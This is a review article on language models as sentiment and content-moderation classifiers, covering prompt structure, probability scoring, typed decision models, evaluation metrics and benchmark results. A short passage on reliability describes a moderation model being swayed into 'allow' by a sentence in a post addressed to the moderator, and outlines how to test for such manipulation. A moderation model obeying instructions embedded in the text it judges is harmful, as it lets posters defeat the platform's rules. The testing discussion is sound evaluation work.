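# Language models as text classifiers for content moderation and sentiment: accuracy, errors and obedience to the stated criterion

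## How a language model is used to classify text

Text classification means assigning a text to one of a fixed set of categories. In sentiment analysis, the text is usually a review or a social media post, and the categories are words such as "positive" and "negative". In content moderation, a platform classifies posts by whether they break one of its rules. A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. A chat model is a language model trained further to follow written instructions, so anyone can use one as a classifier by describing the task in ordinary words and pasting in the text.

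The older method trains a model on labeled examples instead of giving it a written description of the rule. Human annotators label thousands of texts, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match their labels. The finished classifier receives only the text, so it applies the rule only as it learned it from the annotators' past decisions. When a platform changes its definition of harassment, annotators have to label new texts and engineers have to retrain the model, whereas the user of a chat model only has to edit a sentence in the prompt.

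*Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (Willner and Chakrabarti, 2024) describes the basic method for moderation, which is to write the rules as a policy document and send it to the model with the text. Willner had led trust and safety at OpenAI, and Chakrabarti had led the civic integrity product team at Facebook. They thought the models of the time were too expensive per decision, too slow for real-time use and unreliable with long instructions. Cost is now less of a problem. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, sent 346,009 requests to a commercial model for under ten US dollars.

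Trained classifiers are still used. In its *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, a moderation model with open weights, OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on thousands of examples will probably do better on its one task, and that it costs less and answers faster. OpenAI itself first runs small classifiers, tuned to miss little, to decide which content to send to the slower model.

### The parts of a request

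A request to a language model has four parts: an instruction, a criterion (the rule to apply), a list of categories, and the text to judge. Here are two invented requests in full.

| Part | Sentiment request | Moderation request |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Classify the review below. Answer with one category name and nothing else. | Decide whether the post below breaks the rule. Answer with one category name and nothing else. |
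| Criterion | Judge the reviewer's opinion of the product. If the reviewer reports a fault that made the product unusable, the opinion is negative, whatever praise comes with it. | Flag text that gives usable instructions for causing harm. Do not flag text that only mentions harm or warns against it. |
| Categories | positive, negative, mixed | flag, allow |
| Text | "Went up in five minutes and kept us bone dry. On the second trip both poles snapped and we slept in the car." | "My uncle lost two fingers mixing firework powder in his garage. Please leave it to the professionals." |

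The criterion determines the correct answer in both requests. The tent review is negative under the rule as written, though many readers would call it mixed. The post about the uncle mentions homemade explosives but gives no instructions, so the correct verdict is "allow". If a platform banned every mention of homemade explosives, the correct verdict would be "flag".

Some requests leave out the criterion. "Is this post hateful? Answer yes or no" contains an instruction, two categories and a slot for the text, so the model has to rely on whatever notion of hatefulness it learned in training. Professional moderation policies spell out the criterion in detail. Willner and Chakrabarti's sample policy on hate speech defines a protected characteristic, a protected class and a derogatory slur, then sets out four categories, from non-hateful text to text that plans hate crimes. They report that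 a policy without an explicit list of protected groups often led models to neglect some groups, such as gender, or to protect hobbyists. OpenAI recommends including definitions, criteria and four to six short examples close to the boundary, and puts the best length for a policy at 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). All of this is practitioners' advice without published measurements. Even when a policy includes a definition, the model may not use it. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) found in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* that category names can outweigh definitions.

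The model receives the four parts as a single sequence of tokens. Chat formats separate the parts with markers, and OpenAI tells its users to put the policy in the system message and the content in the user message. Both messages are still part of the same input, which is why wording inside a post can affect how the model behaves.

A request like the two above is zero-shot, meaning that it describes the task but includes no labelled examples. The caller can add labelled examples, called demonstrations, to the prompt without changing the model itself. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on labelled examples of the task. Guard models are fine-tuned specifically to flag unsafe or rule-breaking text. Most have a built-in list of what counts as unsafe, but developers have trained some, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, to apply whatever policy the caller supplies.

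### Reading the answer

The simplest way to classify text with a language model is to let the model write a reply and have a program match the reply to a category. This needs no access to the model's internals, and it lets the model reason in writing before it answers. OpenAI's guide offers several formats for the reply, from a single character (0 or 1) to a structured record with the number of the violated rule and a short rationale, and OpenAI claims that asking for a rationale makes the model's reasoning more careful. Matching is the weak point. A reply such as "mostly negative, though the reviewer liked the colour" contains both a category name and a hedge, and a refusal contains no category, so the program needs a policy for such cases. This method also gives no number to show how close the decision was.

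A second way skips the writing. For any prompt a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a researcher can ask how probable each category name would be as the continuation and take the highest. Long names have a handicap here, because the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens and shrinks with each one. The usual remedy is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. In the form that Azizi and colleagues give, with $\pi$ for the prompt, $o_i$ for the name of category $i$, $|o_i|$ for its length in tokens and $k$ for the number of categories:

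$$\ell_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\,\log P(o_i \mid \pi), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{\ell_j}}$$

Dividing a label's log-probability by its number of tokens can change which label the classifier chooses. Suppose the model gives "hateful", a single token, a probability of 0.10, and gives the three tokens of "not hateful" probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 in turn. The raw probability of "not hateful" is the product of these, 0.05, so the classifier chooses "hateful". With length normalisation, the score for "not hateful" is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, about 0.37, while "hateful" stays at 0.10. Rescaled to sum to 1, the scores are 0.79 for "not hateful" and 0.21 for "hateful", so the classifier chooses "not hateful".

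It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Azizi and colleagues compared the length-normalised score with the probability of the first distinguishing token alone, using one family of models and a set of support-ticket routing rules. The two methods agreed within the margin of error throughout, though the category names were short. Deußer and colleagues avoided the problem by giving every option a one-token code (A, B, "Yes", "No") and reading only the probabilities of the codes. For one of their two open models, Qwen3.8-27B, the valid codes held a median of 99.7% of the next-token probability, so ignoring the rest of the vocabulary discarded very little.

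The third way is to use a model built for classification. In September 2026 the company TypeSafe AI released Jev, which generates no text and which introduced the interface of what researchers now call typed decision models. In the definition given by *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026), the caller supplies a text or other data $s$ (the "state"), a question $q$ and a set of options $O$, and the model returns a probability distribution $p(\cdot \mid s, q, O)$ over those options in a single pass. The verdict is the option with the highest probability.

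TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to the product lists three types of question. A "choice" picks from a list, a "score" places the input (called the "state") on an ordered scale, and a "noul" returns the probability that a statement is true. One request can mix them. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (Rastogi, 2026) gives an example in which the state is a complaint about a backpack with a ripped strap. The questions are what the review is mainly about (four described options), how positive it is (five levels) and whether the writer wants a refund (yes or no).

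TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture or training data, so what outsiders know about the workings of typed decision models comes from open imitations, of which one leaderboard lists about 150. In the ones that Azizi and colleagues studied, the software places a marker in the input for each option, a small added layer computes a number $z_i$ at each marker, and a softmax turns the numbers into probabilities:

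$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is a constant that makes the probabilities more or less extreme. The developers train such models on labelled examples from many tasks at once, hoping the models will handle options that were not in the training data. Rastogi built five versions of the added layer on the same small language model and trained them all on the same 15 public datasets. Their accuracy on those sources ranged only from 81.3% to 82.0%. Replacing the 0.6-billion-parameter language model with a 4-billion-parameter one raised accuracy by 4 points on those sources and by 11 points on datasets held out of training. At least in its open versions, then, a typed decision model is a language model with a different output layer, and its accuracy depends mostly on the language model.

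In the launch post *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder Almeida (2026) claims that Jev cannot hallucinate. This is true in the narrow sense that Jev cannot return a category the caller did not offer, but it can still return the wrong one. In Deußer and colleagues' tests, Jev correctly identified the point where a document changes from human to machine authorship 32.2% of the time.

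TypeSafe also advertises calibrated probabilities. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a conference profile of the company, describes the aim as answers that are right about 80% of the time when the model gives them a probability of 80%. Jev also returns a separate "confidence" score, calculated as $(K\,p_{\max}-1)/(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of options and $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability. An even split between two options therefore has a confidence of 0, although each option has a probability of 0.5.

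Similar interfaces appeared within weeks. OpenAI's "Decisions API", which has nearly the same question types, became generally available on 22 October 2026, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026), and Perplexity and Cloudflare also offer decision models.

### Scoring the verdicts

Researchers score a classifier by comparing its verdicts with human labels. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the label. Precision is the share of flagged texts that belong to the category, and recall is the share of the category's texts that the classifier flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either is low. With several categories, researchers either average the F1 of each (macro-F1) or pool the counts across categories and compute a single F1 (micro-F1).

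These measures can give very different impressions of the same classifier, especially when the category is rare. For example, a classifier might check 100,000 posts, of which 1% break a rule, and catch 90% of the violations but wrongly flag 5% of the harmless posts.

| | Breaks the rule | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Let through | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
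| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The classifier's accuracy is 95%, lower than the 99% a program would reach by flagging nothing. Its recall is 90%, but its precision is about 15%, because only 900 of the 5,850 posts it flags break the rules. Its F1 score is 0.26.

Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all texts that truly belong to the category. On a test set in which half the posts break the rule, the same classifier, with the same two error rates, has a precision of 95%. A precision figure from a balanced test set is therefore of little use for judging precision on a live platform, unless the reader also knows how common violations are there.

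Chance-corrected agreement deals with part of this. Two raters who both answer "harmless" nearly every time will agree nearly every time, whether or not either of them has read the posts. Cohen's kappa, the commonest correction for a pair of raters, compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that their overall rates of flagging would produce by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

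A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, $p_o$ is 0.950 and $p_e$ is 0.933, which gives a kappa of 0.25. The program that flags nothing scores 0. Researchers also use kappa to measure agreement between human annotators, who often disagree, and a model's agreement with the labels means little unless it is compared with the annotators' agreement with each other.

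When the model returns a probability, someone has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures performance without depending on a threshold. It is the probability that a random text from the category scores higher than a random text from outside it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

A model with a high AUROC can still classify many texts wrongly. Deußer and colleagues asked Jev to detect manipulative prompts in a set of 116 and measured an AUROC of 0.982. The model ranked the prompts well, but it missed half of the manipulative ones because it scored them below the obvious threshold of 0.5. On a dataset of unfair clauses in terms of service, choosing thresholds on separate labelled examples raised micro-F1 from 0.50 to 0.75 without changing the model. This requires labelled data,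 which a zero-shot user may not have.

### What "reliable" can mean

All of these measures compare a verdict with a human label. People who ask whether a classifier is reliable often want to know something else as well, and the word runs three questions together:

- Does the verdict match human labels?
- Does the verdict follow the stated criterion?
- Does the verdict survive wording in the text that tries to change it?

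A model can agree with most of a dataset's labels without following the rule it was given. For example, a model that flags every post mentioning explosives, whatever the rule, will match the labels well on a dataset where most such posts are dangerous, but it will also flag harmless ones, such as a story about an uncle's missing fingers. A model that applies the rule faithfully to ordinary posts may still switch to "allow" when a post ends with a sentence telling the moderator to approve it.

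Testing whether a model follows the stated criterion and testing whether it resists manipulation require different studies. An ordinary benchmark pairs each text with one criterion and one label, so it cannot distinguish a model that applied the criterion from one whose own idea of the category happened to produce the same label. To distinguish them, a researcher has to keep the text fixed and change the criterion so that the correct label changes too. The researcher should also reword the criterion without changing its meaning and check that the model's label stays the same. To test resistance to manipulation, the researcher keeps the criterion fixed, adds a sentence to the text that should make no difference, and checks whether the model's label changes, even on texts it originally misclassified. Ordinary benchmarks seldom reveal susceptibility to manipulation, because few of the people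 who wrote their texts were trying to steer a classifier. Even purpose-built tests tend to overestimate a model's resistance, because they include a limited number of attacks, while a real attacker who fails can try another wording.

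## Sentiment benchmarks: agreement with human labels

Most of what researchers know about language models as sentiment classifiers comes from benchmarks, which are public collections of reviews, posts or news sentences, each with a human label. Researchers built the best-known ones before chat models existed, to train and test specialised classifiers, so studies usually compare language models with a small model fine-tuned on the same collection. In the early studies, that small model is BERT, which Google released in 2018.

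### ChatGPT in 2023

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) tested the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on 7 tasks and 17 datasets in *Is ChatGPT a Good Sentiment Analyzer?* For most tasks, they asked ChatGPT to propose three prompts and kept the one that did best on about 50 training examples, so the scores they call zero-shot depend slightly on labelled data. The table gives their main results in per cent, with accuracy in the first three rows and F1 in the others.

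| Task | Examples | Fine-tuned baseline | Best specialised system | ChatGPT | ChatGPT, lenient human scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity of a film-review sentence | 872 | 95.5 | 97.5 | 93.1 | |
| Polarity of a named aspect, restaurants | 1,119 | 83.9 | 89.5 | 83.9 | |
| Polarity of a named aspect, laptops | 632 | 77.9 | 83.7 | 76.4 | |
| Find the aspects and their polarity, restaurants | 496 | 77.8 | 78.7 | 69.1 | 83.9 |
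| Find the aspects and their polarity, laptops | 339 | 66.1 | 70.3 | 49.1 | 72.8 |
| Detect a comparison between products | 661 | 93.0 | | 74.9 | |
| Extract the parts of the comparison | 341 | 34.4 | | 9.1 | 51.3 |
| Find the cause of a given emotion | 100 | 69.5 | | 74.0 | |
| Find both the emotion and its cause | 100 | 65.2 | | 52.4 | |

An aspect is the thing an opinion is about, such as the battery in a laptop review. When the prompt named the aspect and ChatGPT only had to choose a polarity, it was about as accurate as BERT. When ChatGPT also had to find the aspects, it scored 9 points lower than BERT on restaurant reviews and 17 points lower on laptop reviews.

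Part of the reason is arithmetic, since an extracted pair counts as correct only if both halves are right. A model that finds the right words 80% of the time and the right polarity 85% of the time, with independent errors, gets 68% of its pairs right. The larger reason seems to be that extraction tests whether a model follows the annotators' conventions. For the sentence "Runs real quick", the annotators had marked "Runs" as a positive aspect, while ChatGPT labeled "Speed" as positive and scored zero. It also lost points for writing that one camera was better than another when the annotators had recorded the second as worse than the first. A fine-tuned model was trained on hundreds of examples of these conventions, but a one-sentence prompt doesn't spell them out. Whole-text polarity depends far less on such conventions, because the film-review task has only two categories and the annotators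 used them in close to their everyday sense.

Wang and colleagues checked this by rescoring the answers by hand. They accepted paraphrases and inexact word boundaries, and ignored reasonable pairs that the annotators had not marked. ChatGPT's F1 on laptops rose from 49 to 73, which suggests that much of the gap came from the form of its answers. The last column of the table does not show that ChatGPT was better than the fine-tuned models, because Wang and colleagues, as they acknowledge, did not rescore those models in the same way.

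*Sentiment Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2023) found the same division across a wider set of 13 tasks and 26 datasets. According to the survey *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026), large models performed satisfactorily on the simpler classification tasks but trailed small fine-tuned models on the more complex ones. The large models were clearly ahead when the small models had only a few labelled examples to learn from. *Zero-Shot to Full-Resource* (2026), a study of aspect-based sentiment across languages, found a similar split. Multilingual fine-tuned models often came within 5 to 8 F1 points of a fully supervised baseline on the simpler classification tasks, but extracting whole opinion structures still benefited from training on the particular task or language.

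### Negation, demonstrations and step-by-step reasoning

Older sentiment classifiers had trouble with negation ("not good") and speculation ("would be good if"), so Wang and colleagues tested both separately. On film-review sentences ChatGPT and BERT tied exactly, with 214 of 236 negation sentences and 81 of 88 speculation sentences correct. BERT had further to fall, since it was ahead on the full set. On named aspects ChatGPT was clearly better:

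| Test set | Examples | BERT accuracy | ChatGPT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants, negation | 1,008 | 70.9% | 79.7% |
| Laptops, negation | 462 | 60.3% | 72.7% |
| Restaurants, speculation | 448 | 64.3% | 77.0% |
| Laptops, speculation | 217 | 40.9% | 47.5% |

The film-review subsets are a rough test because their sentences were selected by keyword, and the keywords for negation include "but", "however" and "although". Many sentences in the negation subset may therefore contain a contrast but no negated opinion. The aspect sets are better evidence because annotators marked them for the purpose. ChatGPT still got more than half the answers wrong on one of them. Tests with sarcasm and with matched pairs of sentences examine such failures more directly.

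In the 2023 tests, putting 27 labelled examples in the prompt raised ChatGPT's F1 on named aspects by 7 points for restaurants and 10 for laptops. When the model also had to find the aspects, a harder task, nine examples raised the laptop score from 49.1 to 56.4 but the restaurant score only from 69.1 to 70.4. In one case the zero-shot model returned "computer performance", which did not occur in the review, and a few examples corrected this. This fits the explanation above, since the examples show the model what form of answer the annotators wanted.

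With nine demonstrations, asking the model to reason step by step before answering lowered the restaurant score from 70.4 to 65.0 and the laptop score from 56.4 to 50.2. Sampling 15 answers with three demonstrations and combining them helped, giving 73.2 for restaurants and 55.0 for laptops, but this required 15 times as many outputs and the scores were still below BERT's.

Later results are mixed. *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (2026) tested three demonstrations and step-by-step reasoning on a range of models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and found results comparable to those without either. In *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), demonstrations worked best for GPT-4o-mini, while reasoning improved irony detection in gemini-1.5-flash by up to 46%. Reasoning may help mainly where the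 literal wording is misleading, but there is too little evidence to be sure. Anyone planning to use either technique would need to test it on their own labelled texts.

### Current models against fine-tuned ones

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) compares models on emotion instead of polarity. The models labelled 12,633 social media texts as joy, sadness, anger or fear, using 10 datasets in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. The three best zero-shot systems were GPT-6 Luna, a general language model from OpenAI, and two typed decision models, Jev and OpenAI's Decisions endpoint. On average, they scored about one macro-F1 point below a small multilingual model fine-tuned on the same dataset as the test.

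That looks like a tie, but the study is too small to prove one. Its confidence intervals are consistent with a gap of 4 to 5 points, and even if the true difference were zero, showing that the two approaches were within 2 points of each other would have required test sets about 4 to 7 times larger. On single datasets, either approach won by as much as 22 points. Some of that spread probably comes from the use of macro-F1 as the measure. Only 0.2% of texts in the German Facebook dataset express fear, or about one of the 439 in the test set, but fear counts for a quarter of macro-F1, so a single classification can change a run's score by up to 25 points. Fine-tuning won by a wide margin only on GoEmotions, a Reddit dataset with nearly 25,000 training texts.

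For someone without labelled data, the more relevant comparison is usually with a classifier that somebody else trained. The three leading systems beat models fine-tuned on another of the datasets by 8 to 15 points and, in an exploratory comparison, beat the strongest public emotion model by about 6 points. The decision format made little difference to quality. OpenAI's endpoint matched the quality of GPT-6 Luna, the model it runs on, and its median response time was a fifth as long.

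In finance the standard benchmark is the Financial PhraseBank, a set of news sentences about listed companies that annotators with financial expertise labeled positive, neutral or negative. In *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, Bisharat and Hean (2026) used the 2,264 sentences on which all annotators agreed. Claude Opus 4.5 matched 93.6% of the labels. Qwen 2.5, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, matched 92.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The best word-list method reached 64.3%. Several finance-specific models scored between 97% and 99.9%, but at least the top two had been trained on the PhraseBank itself. FinBERT-Tone, trained on sentences from analyst reports, is a fairer comparison and scored 91.7%.

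Bisharat and Hean also compared the models' sentiment scores with events outside the benchmark, using 221 earnings announcements by 15 large American firms. Several models' scores were associated with how far earnings beat or missed forecasts, but no model's scores were significantly associated with the next day's share price movement. Models with near-perfect benchmark scores did no better than the rest at predicting that movement. Share prices depend on much besides tone, so the null result is only weak evidence against the labels as a record of how the sentences read. But it gives researchers reason to be cautious about using sentiment as a proxy for something else.

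Results outside English vary more. The survey *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* cites work across 12 languages in which GPT-4's ratings correlated with human annotators' ratings at 0.59 to 0.77, compared with 0.20 to 0.30 for word lists. Two 2026 studies, each of a single language, reached opposite conclusions.

In *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026), a fine-tuned model classified 1,274 Turkish shopping reviews more accurately than any of six open chat models. BERTurk, a Turkish version of BERT fine-tuned on about 5,100 reviews from the same collection, was 83.7% accurate. Among the chat models that answered every item, Qwen3-32B was the most accurate at 77.3%, below even logistic regression on word counts (79.6%). Another chat model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 79.0%, but that figure excludes 148 reviews for which it returned no category. Counting those as errors lowers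 its accuracy to 70%.

In Setswana, a Bantu language with about 8 million speakers, chat models scored higher than fine-tuned ones. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, labelled 3,565 tweets and kept a tenth of the usable ones, about 345, for testing. The best fine-tuned model reached a macro-F1 of 53.6. GPT-5 scored 56.8 with no examples in the prompt and 62.2 with a few, while Gemini 3 scored 57 in both cases. Because the test set is so small, each accuracy figure is uncertain by about 5 points either way, and the chat models were run only once each.

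The difference between the two languages probably reflects both the models and the training data. The Turkish study used open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, well behind the best available in 2026, and gave BERTurk nearly twice as many training texts as the Setswana encoders had. In *Revisiting sentiment analysis for software engineering*, Zhang, Irsan and colleagues (2025) also found that large models did very well without task-specific training, but that small fine-tuned models could still beat them when training data was plentiful or the categories were balanced. A team with several thousand labelled texts from its own source therefore still has reason to fine-tune, at least as a check, while a team with few or none is better off using a strong chat model.

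### Neutral texts and mismatched label sets

Nearly all of the Turkish gap comes from neutral reviews. When Karakaş and Şimşek removed the 288 neutral reviews, accuracy rose to 90.8% for Qwen3-32B and 90.4% for BERTurk, so fine-tuning no longer gave an advantage. BERTurk correctly labelled 61% of the neutral reviews, Qwen3-32B 31% and Llama 3.1 8B 16%. Llama labelled 70% of them positive.

The finance results show that chat models can recognise neutral sentences. On the PhraseBank, the small Qwen 2.5 had an F1 of 94.4 for neutral sentences and 86.2 for positive ones. It helps that neutral is the largest category there, at 61%, and that selecting only unanimously labelled sentences removed the borderline cases. "Neutral" also covers different things in the two datasets. In financial news, a neutral sentence typically reports a fact without good or bad implications for the company. One Turkish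 review labelled neutral advises buyers to order a larger size because the garment is tight, and calls the quality average. BERTurk was trained on thousands of the annotators' decisions, but a reader who had not seen them could reasonably call this lukewarm opinion negative, or mixed if the list offered that option.

The Setswana annotators followed a third convention, which labeled factual statements about bad events neutral and reserved "negative" for explicitly evaluative language. A tweet that reports a fatal accident is neutral under that rule, though many people who hadn't seen the rule would call it negative. A model's score with a bare prompt therefore depends partly on how closely its default use of "neutral" matches the guidelines.

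Differences between label sets cause similar problems elsewhere. *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* offered its models five sentiment categories in its main comparison, even on datasets with only three, so some answers had no matching label. To combine 10 datasets into one task, Piccolo and colleagues kept only their four emotions and removed 5,237 texts that annotators had marked with more than one of the four. This gives each text a single correct answer but excludes texts with mixed feelings, which a live system would have to classify.

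Mismatched conventions hurt fine-tuned models even more. Wang and colleagues sampled 30 sentences from each of 10 datasets and tested BERT on each after training it on the other nine. BERT averaged 70% accuracy, against 78% for ChatGPT without any such training. On financial headlines, BERT got 31% and ChatGPT 87%. BERT reached 82% when trained on the headlines' own dataset, so its low score came from poor transfer from other domains rather than from the headlines themselves.

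### Disputed labels and test texts seen in training

All these scores treat the human label as correct, although annotators disagree. In the Setswana study three native speakers labelled each tweet, and their agreement came to a kappa of 0.76. Abdulmumin and colleagues used a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels. With five labels, the raw agreement is

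$$p_o = 0.76 \times \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{5}\right) + \tfrac{1}{5} \approx 0.81$$

Any two annotators gave the same label to about 81% of tweets. Most of their disagreements (1,448) were between negative and neutral, while 420 were between positive and neutral. GPT-5's best accuracy on the test tweets was 62.5%, so disputed labels can explain some of its errors but are unlikely to explain all of them.

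The same study found that some of the disagreement had little to do with the tweets. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, and two of the three annotators increasingly gave the same label many times in a row. Agreement hardly varied with tweet length but varied greatly with the time between labels. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three annotators labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 for tweets with more than a day between the first and last label. Abdulmumin and colleagues blame fatigue and scheduling, since the later batches overlapped with the students' assignments and exams. The 0.98 is suspiciously high, and students working side by side may have influenced each other. A benchmark built from such labels treats some decisions made by tired annotators as correct and counts a model's disagreement with them as an error.

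Researchers can avoid disputed labels by keeping only the texts on which all annotators agreed, as Bisharat and Hean did, but these texts are easier to classify. Claude's 93.6% accuracy was measured on such sentences, and its accuracy on ordinary financial news is probably lower.

Overlap with training data inflates scores, and the effect may be large on the PhraseBank. The two models that scored 99.7% and 99.9% there had been trained on the same benchmark. The plain FinBERT, at 97.2%, may have had the same advantage, because *Reasoning or Overthinking* (2025) lists a widely used version of it as fine-tuned on 3,101 PhraseBank sentences. The overlap is unknown for commercial chat models, but copies of the film-review sentences have been online since 2013 and copies of the PhraseBank since 2014. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether ChatGPT had seen their test sets,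 and Piccolo and colleagues describe the training data of their zero-shot systems as unknown.

Newly labelled texts remove part of the doubt about memorization. The Setswana tweets are from 2021 and 2022, so a model may have read them, but their labels became public only in 2026, after the release of GPT-5. GPT-5 scores far lower on these tweets than chat models do on the old English benchmarks. However, GPT-5 has probably also read very little Setswana, so its low scores cannot show how much of the English results is due to memorization.

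## Moderation benchmarks: agreement with human labels

In some moderation benchmarks, the human labels are annotators' answers to a general question, such as whether a comment is toxic. In others, they are decisions moderators made while enforcing particular rules. Current language models match the labels well when texts are clearly harmful or clearly harmless, but do much worse when they have to work out which of a community's rules a comment breaks.

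### Toxic comments and Reddit rules in 2023

When chat models appeared, the usual tool for finding toxic comments was the Perspective API, a commercial classifier from Google Jigsaw. *Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2024) compared it with general language models on 10,000 comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, half of them toxic. Five people had rated each comment, and a comment counted as toxic if the median rating was "moderately toxic" or higher. The language models received Jigsaw's one-sentence definition of toxicity.

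| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, threshold 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5, and the much older GPT-3 was only slightly behind. Kumar and colleagues suggest that language models may have reached a plateau on this task. Errors in the labels could also be part of the reason. When two raters reviewed 100 comments that GPT-4 had flagged contrary to their labels, they sided with GPT-4 on 28 of them, and a better model cannot raise its score by classifying such comments correctly.

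Without the definition in the prompt, GPT-3.5's recall on a subsample of 1,000 comments fell from 0.84 to 0.13, while its precision rose from 0.69 to 0.85. A stricter cut-off would produce the same pattern, so the definition may mainly have set how rude a comment had to be for the model to flag it.

In a separate test, Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the description and numbered rules of a Reddit community and asked it whether moderators would remove a comment. They did this for 95 communities, aiming for 500 removed and 500 retained comments from each. The median accuracy was 64%, with a precision of 83% and a recall of 40%. Accuracy was 82% on r/movies but only 38% on r/askscience, where moderators often need expert knowledge. The r/askscience accuracy is probably below 50% because the sample contained more removed comments than retained ones. The precision (87%) and recall (11%) reported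 there would give about 55% accuracy on an even split.

These results also depended on the version of the model. With the same prompts and comments, the March 2023 release of GPT-3.5 had a median recall of 63%, and the June release had 40%. On r/worldnews, two raters reviewed the errors by hand and agreed with the model on 48% of its false positives. Some of these comments plainly broke the rules, but moderators had left them up.

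### Recognising harmful text in 2026

Agreement is much higher in a study of Bluesky, a social network whose moderation decisions are public. Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, gave seven models Bluesky's short descriptions of rude, intolerant and threatening posts. The models matched the moderators' decisions on 84% to 98% of posts. For rudeness, they matched the decisions on 84% to 91% of posts, about as often as human judges agreed with each other (83% to 92%). Three open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card did about as well as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

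Some of the difference from 2023 comes from the tests rather than from better models. Chou and colleagues compared posts that moderators had labelled with random posts that they had not, and left out replies, links and images. The comments in the older toxicity test ranged from harmless to very toxic, with many near the boundary. Some providers' content filters also blocked posts before the model could answer, and Chou and colleagues counted each block as a flag.

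*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared chat models with guard models on requests to chatbots and on the chatbots' replies, again without borderline cases. The guard model Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B flagged 94.9% of harmful requests and none of the 300 harmless ones. The general model gpt-oss-120b flagged 93.5% of the harmful requests and 0.3% of the harmless ones. Qwen3Guard flagged 95.8% of harmful replies and GPT-5.2 flagged 95.4%, both with no false positives. None of these differences between guard and chat models was statistically significant. Qwen3Guard was faster, however, taking 0.13 seconds per reply compared with 1.12 for GPT-5.2. The study did not test GPT-5.4 or several other recent chat models on these texts.

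Scores are lower on collections that include more ambiguous posts. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two typed decision models, Jev and the open-source Laya, on five datasets. In three of the datasets, the model only has to decide whether a text is harmful, without a written policy:

- OLID, 14,046 tweets labelled offensive or not offensive
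- HateXplain, 14,123 posts labelled offensive or normal, after Mazzoni and Failla removed the hateful ones
- ModerationBench, 3,689 Bluesky posts labelled safe or unsafe, with machine-written captions in place of images

On OLID, Jev had an accuracy of 74.4% and an F1 of 66.1. The best version of Detoxify, a family of small trained toxicity classifiers, had a higher accuracy (81.0%) and a similar F1 (65.7). On HateXplain, Jev's F1 of 65.5 was well above Detoxify's best (57.0), but neither is a good result. About 42% of these posts are offensive, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 59, and one that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 58%, close to Jev's 59.8%. Jev did better on ModerationBench, where 70% of posts are safe. Its accuracy there was 84.0%, compared with 46.5% for Laya.

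Models with similar accuracy can make opposite mistakes. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu combined about 200 texts from each of seven safety benchmarks, half harmful and half harmless, and gave the same texts to chat models and guard models. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless texts and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo 2 7B wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%. Two small commercial models, which Hu included only for reference, also missed harmful texts more often than they wrongly flagged harmless ones. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly flagged 10% and missed 19%, and GPT-4.1-mini wrongly flagged 6% and missed 25%.

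Some of these tendencies come from the prompt. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous paired with unsafe ones, Llama's false-positive rate fell from 97% to 33% when Hu swapped the letters standing for "flag" and "do not flag". Rewording the instruction reduced it to 49%. Llama flagged too much in all three versions, but the 85% figure applies to one particular prompt.

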